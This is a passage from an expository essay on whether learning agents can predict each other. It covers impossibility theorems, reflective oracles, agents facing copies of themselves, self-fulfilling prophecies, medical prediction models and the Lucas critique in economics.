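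Foster and Young assume that each player's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game begins, so the probability of drawing exactly 1,619/127 is zero. A different record might lead B to a different forecast, and so to a different critical value for the coke, at which B would be indifferent. But there are only 4^10, or about a million, possible records after ten rounds, and B's forecast depends on the record and not on B's own tastes, which A has never seen. There are therefore at most about a million critical values after ten rounds, and the total probability of drawing any critical value for any future round is still zero. So in every round, at least one player is making a bad forecast.

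The economist James Jordan had already used this kind of argument for players who look only one round ahead. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan for the future and so might settle into a predictable pattern of promises and threats. If both players forecast well over a long stretch of rounds, neither can expect to gain much, because one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and each could roughly break even by tossing a fair coin. But if either became predictable in any round of the stretch, the other could exploit it for a large gain. Both must therefore randomise throughout, which requires each to be exactly indifferent between, for instance, playing heads in every round and playing tails in every round. This indifference is possible only for a set of tastes that has probability zero.

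The full theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium has both players randomise over all their actions. It adds small random disturbances to the payoffs, drawn once and known only privately. If the players optimise perfectly and learn only from observed actions, then for almost all payoffs at least one of them never learns to predict the other. Learning to predict requires only that the average squared forecast error shrink to zero, which allows bad forecasts if they become rare enough.

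It is less clear how often the forecasts must fail. A draft of the paper describes bad forecasts in almost every period, but the abstract of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), refers only to "a positive fraction of the time".

Because the theorem holds for every learning rule, a better simplicity prior or programming language would not help. The theorem does require the payoffs to come from a continuous range. *Belief Learning* explains that if the actual combination of payoffs had positive probability from the start, players with suitable beliefs could learn to predict each other. For every finite game whose payoffs contain normally distributed disturbances, Foster and Young prove only that prediction fails with positive probability. That probability could be tiny in a game very unlike matching pennies, since the disturbances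 would have to change the nature of the game.

### Regular averages and imprecise players

Foster and Young point out that under fictitious play in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach those of the Nash equilibrium, with each side of the coin coming up about half the time. Counting heads and tails may therefore not reveal the players' prediction errors. Suppose that A begins as if B had already played heads 1.5 times and tails twice, while B begins as if A had played heads twice and tails 1.5 times. A then plays tails for 3 rounds, heads for 7 and tails for 11. In round 10, B gives heads a probability of 0.64, although A is certain to play it. The runs keep getting longer, but neither player ever uses them to predict the other.

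An outsider can also succeed at predicting a population. Suppose the outsider knows how tastes vary across the population but not what this particular B likes. The outsider can then give accurate odds for the population as a whole, even though each B has a definite plan for the next round and different Bs have different plans. *Belief Learning* describes a standard under which this counts as successful prediction. Foster and Young instead require forecasts to match the actual opponent's strategy, and they note that even the best population forecasts are wrong for almost every individual. The weaker standard might be enough for a business with thousands of customers, but not for a trader facing a single rival.

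The assumption of perfect optimisation matters more. Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, studies players who depart from it slightly and smoothly. They choose the better action more often as its advantage grows, but always have some chance of choosing the other. In ordinary matching pennies with a stake of 1, for example, B might play tails with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10g)), where g is how much more B expects to gain from tails than from heads. The table shows how this B and a perfect optimiser respond to their forecasts of A.

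| B's forecast that A plays heads | Perfect optimiser plays tails | Imprecise B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | any probability | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The imprecise player's response has no jump, so the player can randomise without meeting the impossible condition of being exactly indifferent between actions. Removing the jump also gave the road example a fixed point.

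Noguchi proves that there are priors with which players who optimise only approximately learn to predict each other to within any chosen margin, provided that their imprecision is small enough for the game. Play then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium* (Noguchi, 2015) shows that a single set of priors works for every finite game with slight disturbances to its payoffs. Foster and Young's impossibility result therefore depends on exact optimisation, which no real person or firm achieves. Nachbar's theorem still holds when optimisation is approximate, but Noguchi argues that it leaves convergence possible because its learnability condition requires players to forecast well whichever of their own strategies they use, including ones they would never choose.

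Noguchi's result shows that suitable priors exist, but it does not justify simplicity priors. Noguchi constructs the priors for the purpose, making each player's prior detailed enough to cover the patterns included in the other player's prior. Two learners who chose their priors separately, each favouring short programs in its own language, would have no guarantee of this coverage.

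## The reply that learners can include each other in their hypotheses

The impossibility theorems describe players whose best responses fall outside the set of strategies their opponents consider possible. One reply is to look for a set that contains the best responses of every player who uses it as their set of hypotheses.

Adding missing strategies to a smaller set doesn't achieve this. Suppose A's best response is missing from B's hypotheses, and B adds it. B now has different beliefs about A, so B's own best response may change to a strategy that is missing from A's hypotheses. If A adds that strategy, A's best response may change too, and so on. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and conclude that the set must be a fixed point, which means it must contain from the start the optimal agents defined over it.

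Small sets of this kind are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scores higher in any single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects such an opponent does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a strategy in the set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best response.

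### How a reflective oracle answers

A set containing all programs leads to a regress. If A predicts B by running B's program, and B's program predicts A by running A's, neither run ever finishes. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed that programs should query an oracle about each other instead of running each other. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a fixed type. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle.

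Each question names a program, an input (such as the record of play so far) and a threshold p. It asks whether the program, given that input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

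Some programs run forever without producing an output. The oracle assigns the probability of this happening to an output of 0 or 1, so that every program's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. Another program can then find these probabilities to any precision by asking the oracle whether the probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on.

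For example, suppose A and B play one round of matching pennies, where A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. A's program checks whether B's program plays heads with probability greater than 1/2, and plays heads if so and tails if not. B's program runs the same check on A's program, but plays tails if so and heads if not.

Suppose the oracle always answered yes to A. A would then play heads for certain, so the oracle would have to answer yes to B, and B would play tails. The correct answer to A would then be no, which is a contradiction. Always answering no to A leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer A at random, which the third rule allows only if B plays heads with probability exactly 1/2. B does so only if the oracle also answers B with a fair coin toss, and this requires A to play heads with probability exactly 1/2. The only consistent answers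 are therefore a fair coin toss for each player. Each player then knows the other's true odds and plays a best response to them, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

Randomising also defeats the diagonal argument. A program can query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule permits a coin toss in that case. The program can't contradict the oracle because the answer to a borderline question carries no information.

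### What agents with an oracle can learn

Leike and colleagues consider the set of all programs that can query a fixed reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy. They prove that it also includes the mixture of all its members under a simplicity prior, and a best response to that mixture. To find a best response, a program queries the oracle about which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are equally good. Learners who share the oracle therefore give each other's strategies positive probability, and so have a grain of truth.

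They also prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses at each answer that eventually converges on the right one, although nobody can tell when a guess has become good enough. The program in their proof starts with rough answers to a few questions. It checks these answers by running the programs the questions are about for a few steps, then adds more questions and makes the answers more precise. When it finds an inconsistency, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has only finitely many alternatives, so the program eventually stops revising it.

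A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In one of the paper's examples, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that they have an opponent. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second wins one-third and could also win them all, by repeatedly playing tails, tails, heads. Each keeps to its routine because its prior gives a high probability to earning nothing ever again if it departs from it, so neither finds out that this belief is false.

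Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent using it picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while before picking again. It therefore sometimes tests hypotheses it considers unlikely by acting on them. Leike and colleagues prove that when agents use limit-computable strategies of this kind in any computable game, with any number of players, the probability that an agent's strategy is within any given positive margin of a best response approaches 1.

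The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. It also compares the agent's strategy with the best one still available from its present position. An agent that ruined its prospects while testing a false hypothesis could therefore meet this standard by doing as well as it still could.

Cole Wyeth and colleagues, including two who wrote the 2016 paper, extended these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They show that when players know the game and it repeats, Thompson sampling is unnecessary. Ordinary Bayesian players who share an oracle satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing heads about half the time. The 2016 paper had suggested this result without fully proving it. It had also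 stated that players must know their opponents are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain how this is compatible with the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's theorem has an extra condition for players who randomise. For every randomising strategy in the set, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy that only picks actions to which the randising strategy gives more than some minimum probability. The set of programs with an oracle doesn't meet this condition, because some of its randomising strategies contradict every deterministic strategy in the set at some point.

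Foster and Young's theorem relies on a player with randomly drawn tastes almost never being exactly indifferent between two actions. A reflective oracle has enough freedom in how it completes the odds of programs that never finish to adjust the forecasts to the player's tastes and make two actions exactly equal in value. This doesn't refute the theorem, because Foster and Young draw tastes from a continuous range. Almost all numbers in such a range are uncomputable, even with the oracle's help, so players with those tastes are outside the set.

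### Agents that predict their own actions

The hypotheses so far describe the game and the other players but leave out the learner. In the work of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates the learner's own actions along with everything it observes. The learner's choice is then evidence about which universe it lives in, and this can change its forecast of what others are doing at the same moment.

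The choice is informative only if the prior links the learner's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to the rest of the universe. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π)·w(ν))]

where π is the policy, ν is everything else, including other agents, and w is prior probability. S is zero if the prior treats the two as independent. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits that a joint description saves over two separate ones.

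Sharing code saves the most bits when the agents are copies of each other. Suppose an agent's program takes 100 bits. A universe with two unrelated agents of this size needs 200 bits to specify them, while a universe with two copies needs 100 bits plus an instruction to use the program twice, say 5 bits. The simplicity prior therefore makes the copies 2^95 times as probable as any particular unrelated pair of that size. Agents that share only part of their code, such as AI systems built on the same base model, save fewer bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior always links policies to their surroundings on average, whatever the programming language.

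But the theorem guarantees only that the average link is above zero, so it could be very small. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that S measures any kind of dependence, so a prior that paired agents with their opposites could also score highly. And the factor of 2^95 compares one universe with one other. An agent has a single exact copy but an enormous number of possible unrelated partners, whose combined probability is about 2^5, or 32, times the copy's. On these numbers, the agent would need a good deal of evidence before expecting to meet a copy, whereas Meulemans and colleagues suggest that description length supports a large prior probability of meeting one.

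### Playing against a copy

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this makes. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other player is a copy, who will make the same choice, and let c be the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. The expected payoffs are

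cooperate: 2p + (1 − p)·2c

defect: p + (1 − p)·(1 + 2c)

The difference is 2p − 1, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above one half. A standard learner would defect even if it were certain of facing a copy, because it treats the other player's move as independent of its own.

Meulemans and colleagues also analyse a repeated version, in which two identical agents care only about the current round and don't know they are identical. Suppose the odds against the other player being a copy start at 32 to 1, and an unrelated player has an even chance of defecting in each of the early rounds. A copy always makes the same move as the agent, so each round in which both defect doubles the odds that the other player is a copy.

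| Rounds of joint defection | Odds, copy to unrelated player | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 32 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 to 1 | +0.33 |

If ties lead to defection, both agents defect for six rounds, cooperate in the seventh, and keep cooperating because each further match is more evidence of a copy. But this result depends on the prior. If the agents thought that many unrelated players defect forever, joint defection would soon stop being evidence of a copy, and the agents might never cooperate. A player who imitated an agent for ten rounds to exploit it in the eleventh would also look like a copy until then.

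Under causal decision theory, this reasoning is wrong, because an agent should consider only what its action would cause. The players move at the same time, so neither choice affects the other, and defecting earns one unit more whatever the copy does. The simultaneous moves also have no influence on each other in any universe of Meulemans and colleagues' model. The agent in that model cooperates because it follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Defenders of that theory reply that one copy cannot defect while the other cooperates, so it makes no sense to aim for that outcome.

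Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential decision theory because it allows new forms of cooperation and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, who disputes whether the cooperation is rational.

Experience may not settle the matter for the agents either. Two agents who always cooperate never observe what would follow a defection. Their record fits both the belief "if I defected, so would the other", which makes cooperating the best choice, and the belief "if I defected, the other would still cooperate", which makes defecting the best choice. Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium that requires beliefs to agree with what happens but constrains beliefs about actions nobody takes much less. Similarly, a navigation app that always displays the same forecast gets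 no data on how drivers would react to a different one.

### What the repair costs

No machine can run these agents exactly. Any approximation that a machine can run is a computable learner, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

The agents also need to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. One consistent oracle has both drivers keeping left, and another has both keeping right. If one driver consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they will collide, even though each has correctly followed a consistent oracle. Sharing an oracle therefore partly coordinates the agents before any learning begins. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of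 a single mind.

The oracle also interferes with the simplicity prior, because it fills in the missing output probabilities of programs that never finish and can do so in ways unrelated to their complexity. Meulemans and colleagues therefore propose a "reflective universal inductor" as an alternative. Its oracle answers questions only about the mixture's own predictions and gives no weight to outputs that never appear. This oracle is tied to one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Programs can also consult it only a limited number of times per output, so agents that use it have to plan approximately. They come close to an equilibrium if they plan further ahead and more precisely over time. Meulemans and colleagues construct a programming language and a computable environment in which an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead never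 settles on a best response, even though it has a grain of truth.

The guarantees don't cover opponents outside the set of hypotheses, whichever oracle the agents use. Such an opponent might have a strategy that needs a more powerful oracle, or preferences that no program can compute. Practical learners have much smaller sets of hypotheses, so the opponents outside them would include many ordinary people and firms.

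Infra-Bayesian learning, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses this problem differently. Its hypotheses can be partial models, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a partial model might specify that an opponent always plays heads in even-numbered rounds, without specifying how it plays in odd-numbered ones. A partial model is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. In matching pennies, an agent using this model would exploit the opponent in even rounds and toss a fair coin in odd ones, which breaks even on average against any opponent who can't foresee the toss.

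The learner then needs only a true partial description of its opponent among its hypotheses, not the opponent's whole program. But the guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the payoff the learner can secure in the worst case that the partial description allows. A learner whose models leave much of the opponent's behavior unspecified may miss gains that a full prediction would have allowed.

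## The sociological view: forecasts that make themselves true or false

The impossibility theorems concern opponents who make a learner's forecasts fail. Sociologists have paid more attention to forecasts that come true because people believe them and act on them. A learner who only compares forecasts with outcomes will find nothing wrong with these forecasts.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named this problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The essay starts from the earlier sociologist W. I. Thomas's principle that people respond to what they believe about a situation, and their response has real consequences even if the belief is false. Its main illustration is the fictional Last National Bank in 1932, which is solvent and can quickly turn a large part of its resources into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings,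 the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. No bank can repay everyone at once, so a rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank if enough people believe it.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the false idea come true. In a bank run, the forecast "this bank will fail" turns out to be correct, but it rests on the false belief that the bank was already insolvent and would have failed whatever its depositors thought. Merton contrasts such prophecies with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

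The bank example also has two fixed points, meaning forecasts that come true if the public believes them. Suppose the bank can repay 30% of its deposits at short notice, and depositors withdraw their money only if they expect others to withdraw more than that. If everyone expects calm, nobody withdraws and the bank survives. If everyone expects a run, they all withdraw and it fails.

Merton's main concern was racial exclusion in the United States. White union members justified excluding Black workers by saying that these workers broke strikes and accepted low wages. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and barred from unions did take strikers' jobs. The exclusion had helped to produce the behaviour that the unionists used to justify it. Merton gives a similar example from education. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on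 the average Black pupil, and a politician from the state then cited the small number of Black physicians as proof of inferiority.

Merton calls the result in such cases a "reign of error", in which the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

### A false theory with a perfect record

The union example shows why self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem for induction. One hypothesis is that Black workers break strikes, and another is that workers break strikes when unions exclude them. As long as every union excludes Black workers, both hypotheses make the same predictions about them, so observing more strikes doesn't change the relative odds. The first hypothesis is shorter because it doesn't mention union policy, so a simplicity prior favours it for as long as the exclusion lasts.

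A navigation app that always displays the same forecast has a similar problem, but its engineers can easily vary the display. A unionist who believes the first hypothesis sees no reason to admit Black workers and find out what happens. The regret bound for the Solomonoff mixture doesn't help either, because the false hypothesis is wrong only about a policy nobody tries. The sociologist Barry Barnes later called this kind of process "bootstrapped induction". The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists this term among several names for Merton's idea.

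Only a change in policy can produce evidence against the false hypothesis. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. If the hypothesis were true, Black workers would have kept breaking strikes in those industries.

Merton doubted that education campaigns could end such beliefs, and recommended changing institutions instead. His example was federal deposit insurance, which guarantees savings if a bank fails. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the years around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the government introduced the insurance. Other banking laws and the economic recovery probably account for part of the fall. But insurance changes the response law, because depositors who hear a rumour no longer need to act on it.

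### Can a public forecast be correct?

In a footnote to his essay, Merton calls the opposite case, a self-defeating forecast, a "suicidal prophecy". According to Perdomo, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because the public's reaction can make them wrong. Suppose an institute forecasts a high price for wheat. Farmers plant more, and the price falls. If the institute anticipates this and forecasts a low price, farmers plant less and the price rises, so each correction seems to produce a new error.

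Two 1954 papers answered this argument, one by Herbert Simon and the other, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani. They showed that a correct public forecast exists if the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Some forecast between the high and low wheat prices is then still correct after farmers react to it.

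Simon was writing about elections, which make the argument easy to follow. Let p be the published forecast of candidate A's share of the vote, and let R(p) be the share that A receives once voters have seen the forecast. The forecast misses by

g(p) = R(p) − p

The reasoning is the same as for a road whose jam probability changes continuously. Since g cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. This holds whether voters move towards the predicted winner or away from it.

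For example, suppose A would receive 54% if the forecast were a tie. With an underdog effect, some voters switch to whichever candidate is behind, so each point in A's forecast above 50 costs A half a point. With a bandwagon effect, voters switch to the leader, and each point above 50 gains A half a point:

underdog: R(p) = 54 − 0.5·(p − 50)

bandwagon: R(p) = 54 + 0.5·(p − 50)

| Published forecast for A (%) | Result with underdog effect (%) | Result with bandwagon effect (%) |
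|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 52.7 | 52.7 | 55.3 |
| 54.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| 58.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 |

A pollster who ignores the reaction and publishes 54% is wrong by two points in both cases. The correct forecast is about 52.7% with the underdog effect and 58% with the bandwagon effect. With several parties, the forecast has several numbers, and the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

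### What the existence proof leaves out

Votes come in whole numbers, so an electorate's reaction to a forecast can't be perfectly continuous. This makes little difference if voters in a large electorate switch at many different forecasts, because the result then changes in tiny steps and some forecast will be almost exactly right. It matters more if many voters switch at the same forecast. Suppose a small party needs 5% of the vote to win seats, and supporters of an allied party vote for it only when it is forecast to fall short. If it receives 7% after any forecast below 5%, and 4% after any forecast of 5% or more, no published forecast can be correct.

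Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of an exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

Perdomo points out that the 1954 papers also did not explain how to find the correct forecast. A pollster would need to know how voters react to every possible forecast, but each election reveals their reaction to only one. Algorithms that learn calibrated forecasts from repeated trials came much later.

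The proof also does not show that a correct forecast is a good one to publish. Suppose the bandwagon effect is stronger, so that A receives 40% after any forecast up to 45% and 60% after any forecast of 55% or more, with the result rising linearly in between. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% are then all correct. The pollster can make A lose by publishing 40% or win by publishing 60%, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

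### Medical predictions that confirm themselves

Hospitals face a similar problem when they use predictions to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a model can harm patients and still appear accurate. In their hypothetical example, a cancer hospital gives every patient radiotherapy until its survival model leads doctors to withhold it from those with fast-growing tumours, who benefit most from the treatment.

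Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group but raises six-month survival in the second from 20% to 40%. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, which here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
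|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's accuracy score (AUC) goes up. A hospital that monitored only that score would conclude that the model was working well.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly simple conditions. Before the model arrives, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. The model then divides patients into two groups using a yes-or-no feature, and the hospital treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, in this case survival. The mix of patients stays the same. If treatment never lowers the chance of survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall after the hospital adopts the model. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the change harms patients whenever the group that loses treatment was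 benefiting from it. The model's accuracy on past data makes no difference to these results.

A useful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose a hospital starts giving a protective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack. If the drug works, fewer of them have heart attacks, and their heart attack rate moves closer to that of other patients. The model's AUC then falls, and managers might withdraw it even though it is saving lives.

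In the cancer example, checking calibration would reveal the harm at first, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the hospital's analysts then retrained the model on the new data, it would predict 20% for these patients and be calibrated again, while doctors continued to withhold the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial in which only some caregivers have access to the model. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups would show whether using the model helps.

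It is unclear how often real hospitals cause this kind of harm. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The paper also identifies a real policy of the same type, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This policy would be harmful only if some patients who receive less treatment would have benefited from more.

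### How strong are these effects?

Research on teachers' expectations offers some of the best evidence on how strong self-fulfilling effects usually are. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published an experiment in which they told teachers that certain pupils had unusual academic potential. They had chosen these pupils at random, but the pupils still made larger gains on tests by the end of the year. Rosenthal soon tried to repeat the result at another school and found no effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) cites a later review in which only just over a third of the replications found a statistically significant effect.

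Hill and Jones studied school records from North Carolina, where teachers rate each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale. Pupils also take standardised multiple-choice tests, so teachers cannot influence the marking. Because a high rating may just mean that the pupil is good at the subject, Hill and Jones measured each teacher's general optimism using ratings of pupils from other years. They then compared the same pupil's scores under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised test scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. As a check, they confirmed that the expectations of a pupil's future teachers had no effect on current scores. The gains generally did not last into later years.

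These findings fit the view of the psychologist Lee Jussim, whose *Teacher Expectations* (2007) concludes from 40 years of research that teachers' expectations are mostly accurate and that their self-fulfilling effects are typically small but occasionally large. An earlier review, Jussim and Harber's *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), suggests that expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling.

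Other researchers consider the effects powerful. *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reviews studies comparing teachers who readily believe stereotypes about pupils with teachers who do not. The expectation effects of the two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations, but the review found only three researchers who had examined such differences between teachers in at least three studies. The two sides also measure different things, so the average effect could be small even if the effect among the most biased teachers is large.

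The size of a false belief's effect on the outcome determines whether experience can correct it. Suppose a teacher overestimates a pupil by one standard deviation, and this raises the pupil's score by 0.2 standard deviations. The pupil still scores 0.8 standard deviations below the teacher's forecast. If the teacher then expects the pupil to repeat this score, the overestimate shrinks to 0.2, and after another round to 0.04. This is consistent with Jussim and Harber's finding that the effects of teachers' expectations may be more likely to fade than to accumulate. A false belief is fully confirmed only if people's reactions close the whole gap between the forecast and what would have happened otherwise, as they do in a bank run.

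Jussim and Harber also suggest that powerful effects may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups, which were Merton's main concern. Hill and Jones cite a study of grocery stores in which ethnic-minority employees put in less effort when they worked for managers biased against minorities.

But even strong expectations about race do not always fulfil themselves. Merton studied a housing project in Pittsburgh where half the families were Black and half were white. Only one in 25 white residents had expected race relations to go smoothly, and five times as many had expected serious trouble. Three-quarters of the most apprehensive later said that the races got along fairly well. Living alongside Black neighbours had shown them that their fears were wrong, whereas a union that never admits Black workers does not get that evidence.

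## The Lucas critique: relations that fail when policy relies on them

Governments and central banks use statistical models to choose policies as well as to forecast. People respond to the policy, whether or not they ever see a forecast. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these responses made the large economic models of the time useless for comparing policies, however well they forecast. These models summarise the decision rules of households and firms, such as how much of a pay rise people spend. The rules depend on what people expect, which depends on how the government behaves. A new policy therefore changes the relations that the government used to predict its effects.

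The founders of econometrics already knew about this problem. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, trace it to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1938 called a relation "autonomous" if it survives changes elsewhere in the economy. Frisch complained that Jan Tinbergen's model of the business cycle contained only relations that happened to hold together in the data.

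### A trade-off that disappears

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Suppose that, in per cent,

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)

Firms and workers build expected inflation into prices and wages, and they ask for more when unemployment is below 5% and labour is scarce. Inflation has averaged 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. The data then show

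inflation = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment

This relation fits perfectly, and a government that relies on it will conclude that it can hold unemployment at 3% forever by accepting 3% inflation. But suppose people start to expect inflation to match last year's rate.

| Year with 3% unemployment | Predicted inflation (%) | Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
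| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The prediction is right for one year and then falls further behind each year. Lucas noted a similar pattern in existing models, which had roughly forecast the start of the inflation then under way but not the worsening trade-off that followed.

People in this example underestimate inflation by a point every year, and they would presumably notice. In Lucas's version, they understand the policy, so their forecasts are right on average. If expected and actual inflation are equal, the first equation gives 5% unemployment at any rate of inflation. The plan to hold unemployment at 3% then has no fixed point, because no rate of inflation that people correctly expect can produce 3% unemployment.

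Policy also affects how strongly output responds to surprises. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They respond only to the part they attribute to their own market, which is a fraction

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the unexpected rise, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If both variances are 1, sellers respond to half of the rise. If erratic policy raises σ² to 9, they respond to only a tenth. A government that often uses surprise inflation to stimulate output therefore weakens its effect.

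### One tax credit, two responses

Expectations can also make a policy more powerful than past data suggest. An investment tax credit refunds part of the cost of new equipment. In 1967, the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits, assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often introduce a credit to lift investment during a slump and then withdraw it. A firm that expects the withdrawal has a strong reason to buy equipment before the credit ends.

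Lucas compared the two cases. Let r be the annual cost of capital and d the rate at which equipment wears out. Let q be the chance that a credit now absent will be available next year, and p the chance that an existing credit will continue. Switching on the credit then raises the amount of equipment firms want by

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)] / (r + d)

times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implies. With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15, a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years (p = 0, q = 0.2) has about 4.5 times the effect. The firms have the same technology and the same aims in both cases, and differ only in what they expect the government to do.

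Lucas argued that some changes in people's decision rules happen at once. He was replying to some economists who hoped that the rules would change slowly, leaving the old relations usable for a few quarters. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, households that plan ahead cut their spending by less than the tax. The share of after-tax income that they spend jumps immediately, so a model based on the old share gives the wrong forecast.

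### Which model is simpler?

The equation "inflation = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment" is a reduced-form relation, a statistical pattern between observed quantities that does not model the decisions behind it. A structural model describes those decisions. Its structural parameters, such as preferences and technologies, are supposed to stay the same when policy changes.

If the central bank publishes an inflation target and people expect inflation to match it, the structural model is "inflation = target + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)". If each number takes 8 bits to encode and the instruction to look up the target takes 20, the reduced-form relation takes 16 bits and the structural model takes 36. A simplicity prior therefore favours the reduced-form relation by 2^20, or about a million to one. While the target stays at 2%, more data doesn't change these odds, because the two make identical predictions.

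Each change of target adds 16 bits to the reduced-form description, 8 for a new intercept and 8 for the date of the change. The description takes 32 bits to cover two targets and 48 to cover three, while the structural model still takes 36. When the central bank announces a fourth target, the structural model gives a forecast immediately, but the reduced-form description has no intercept for the new target. A simplicity prior can therefore lead a learner to the structural model if the data cover several policies and include the announced targets.

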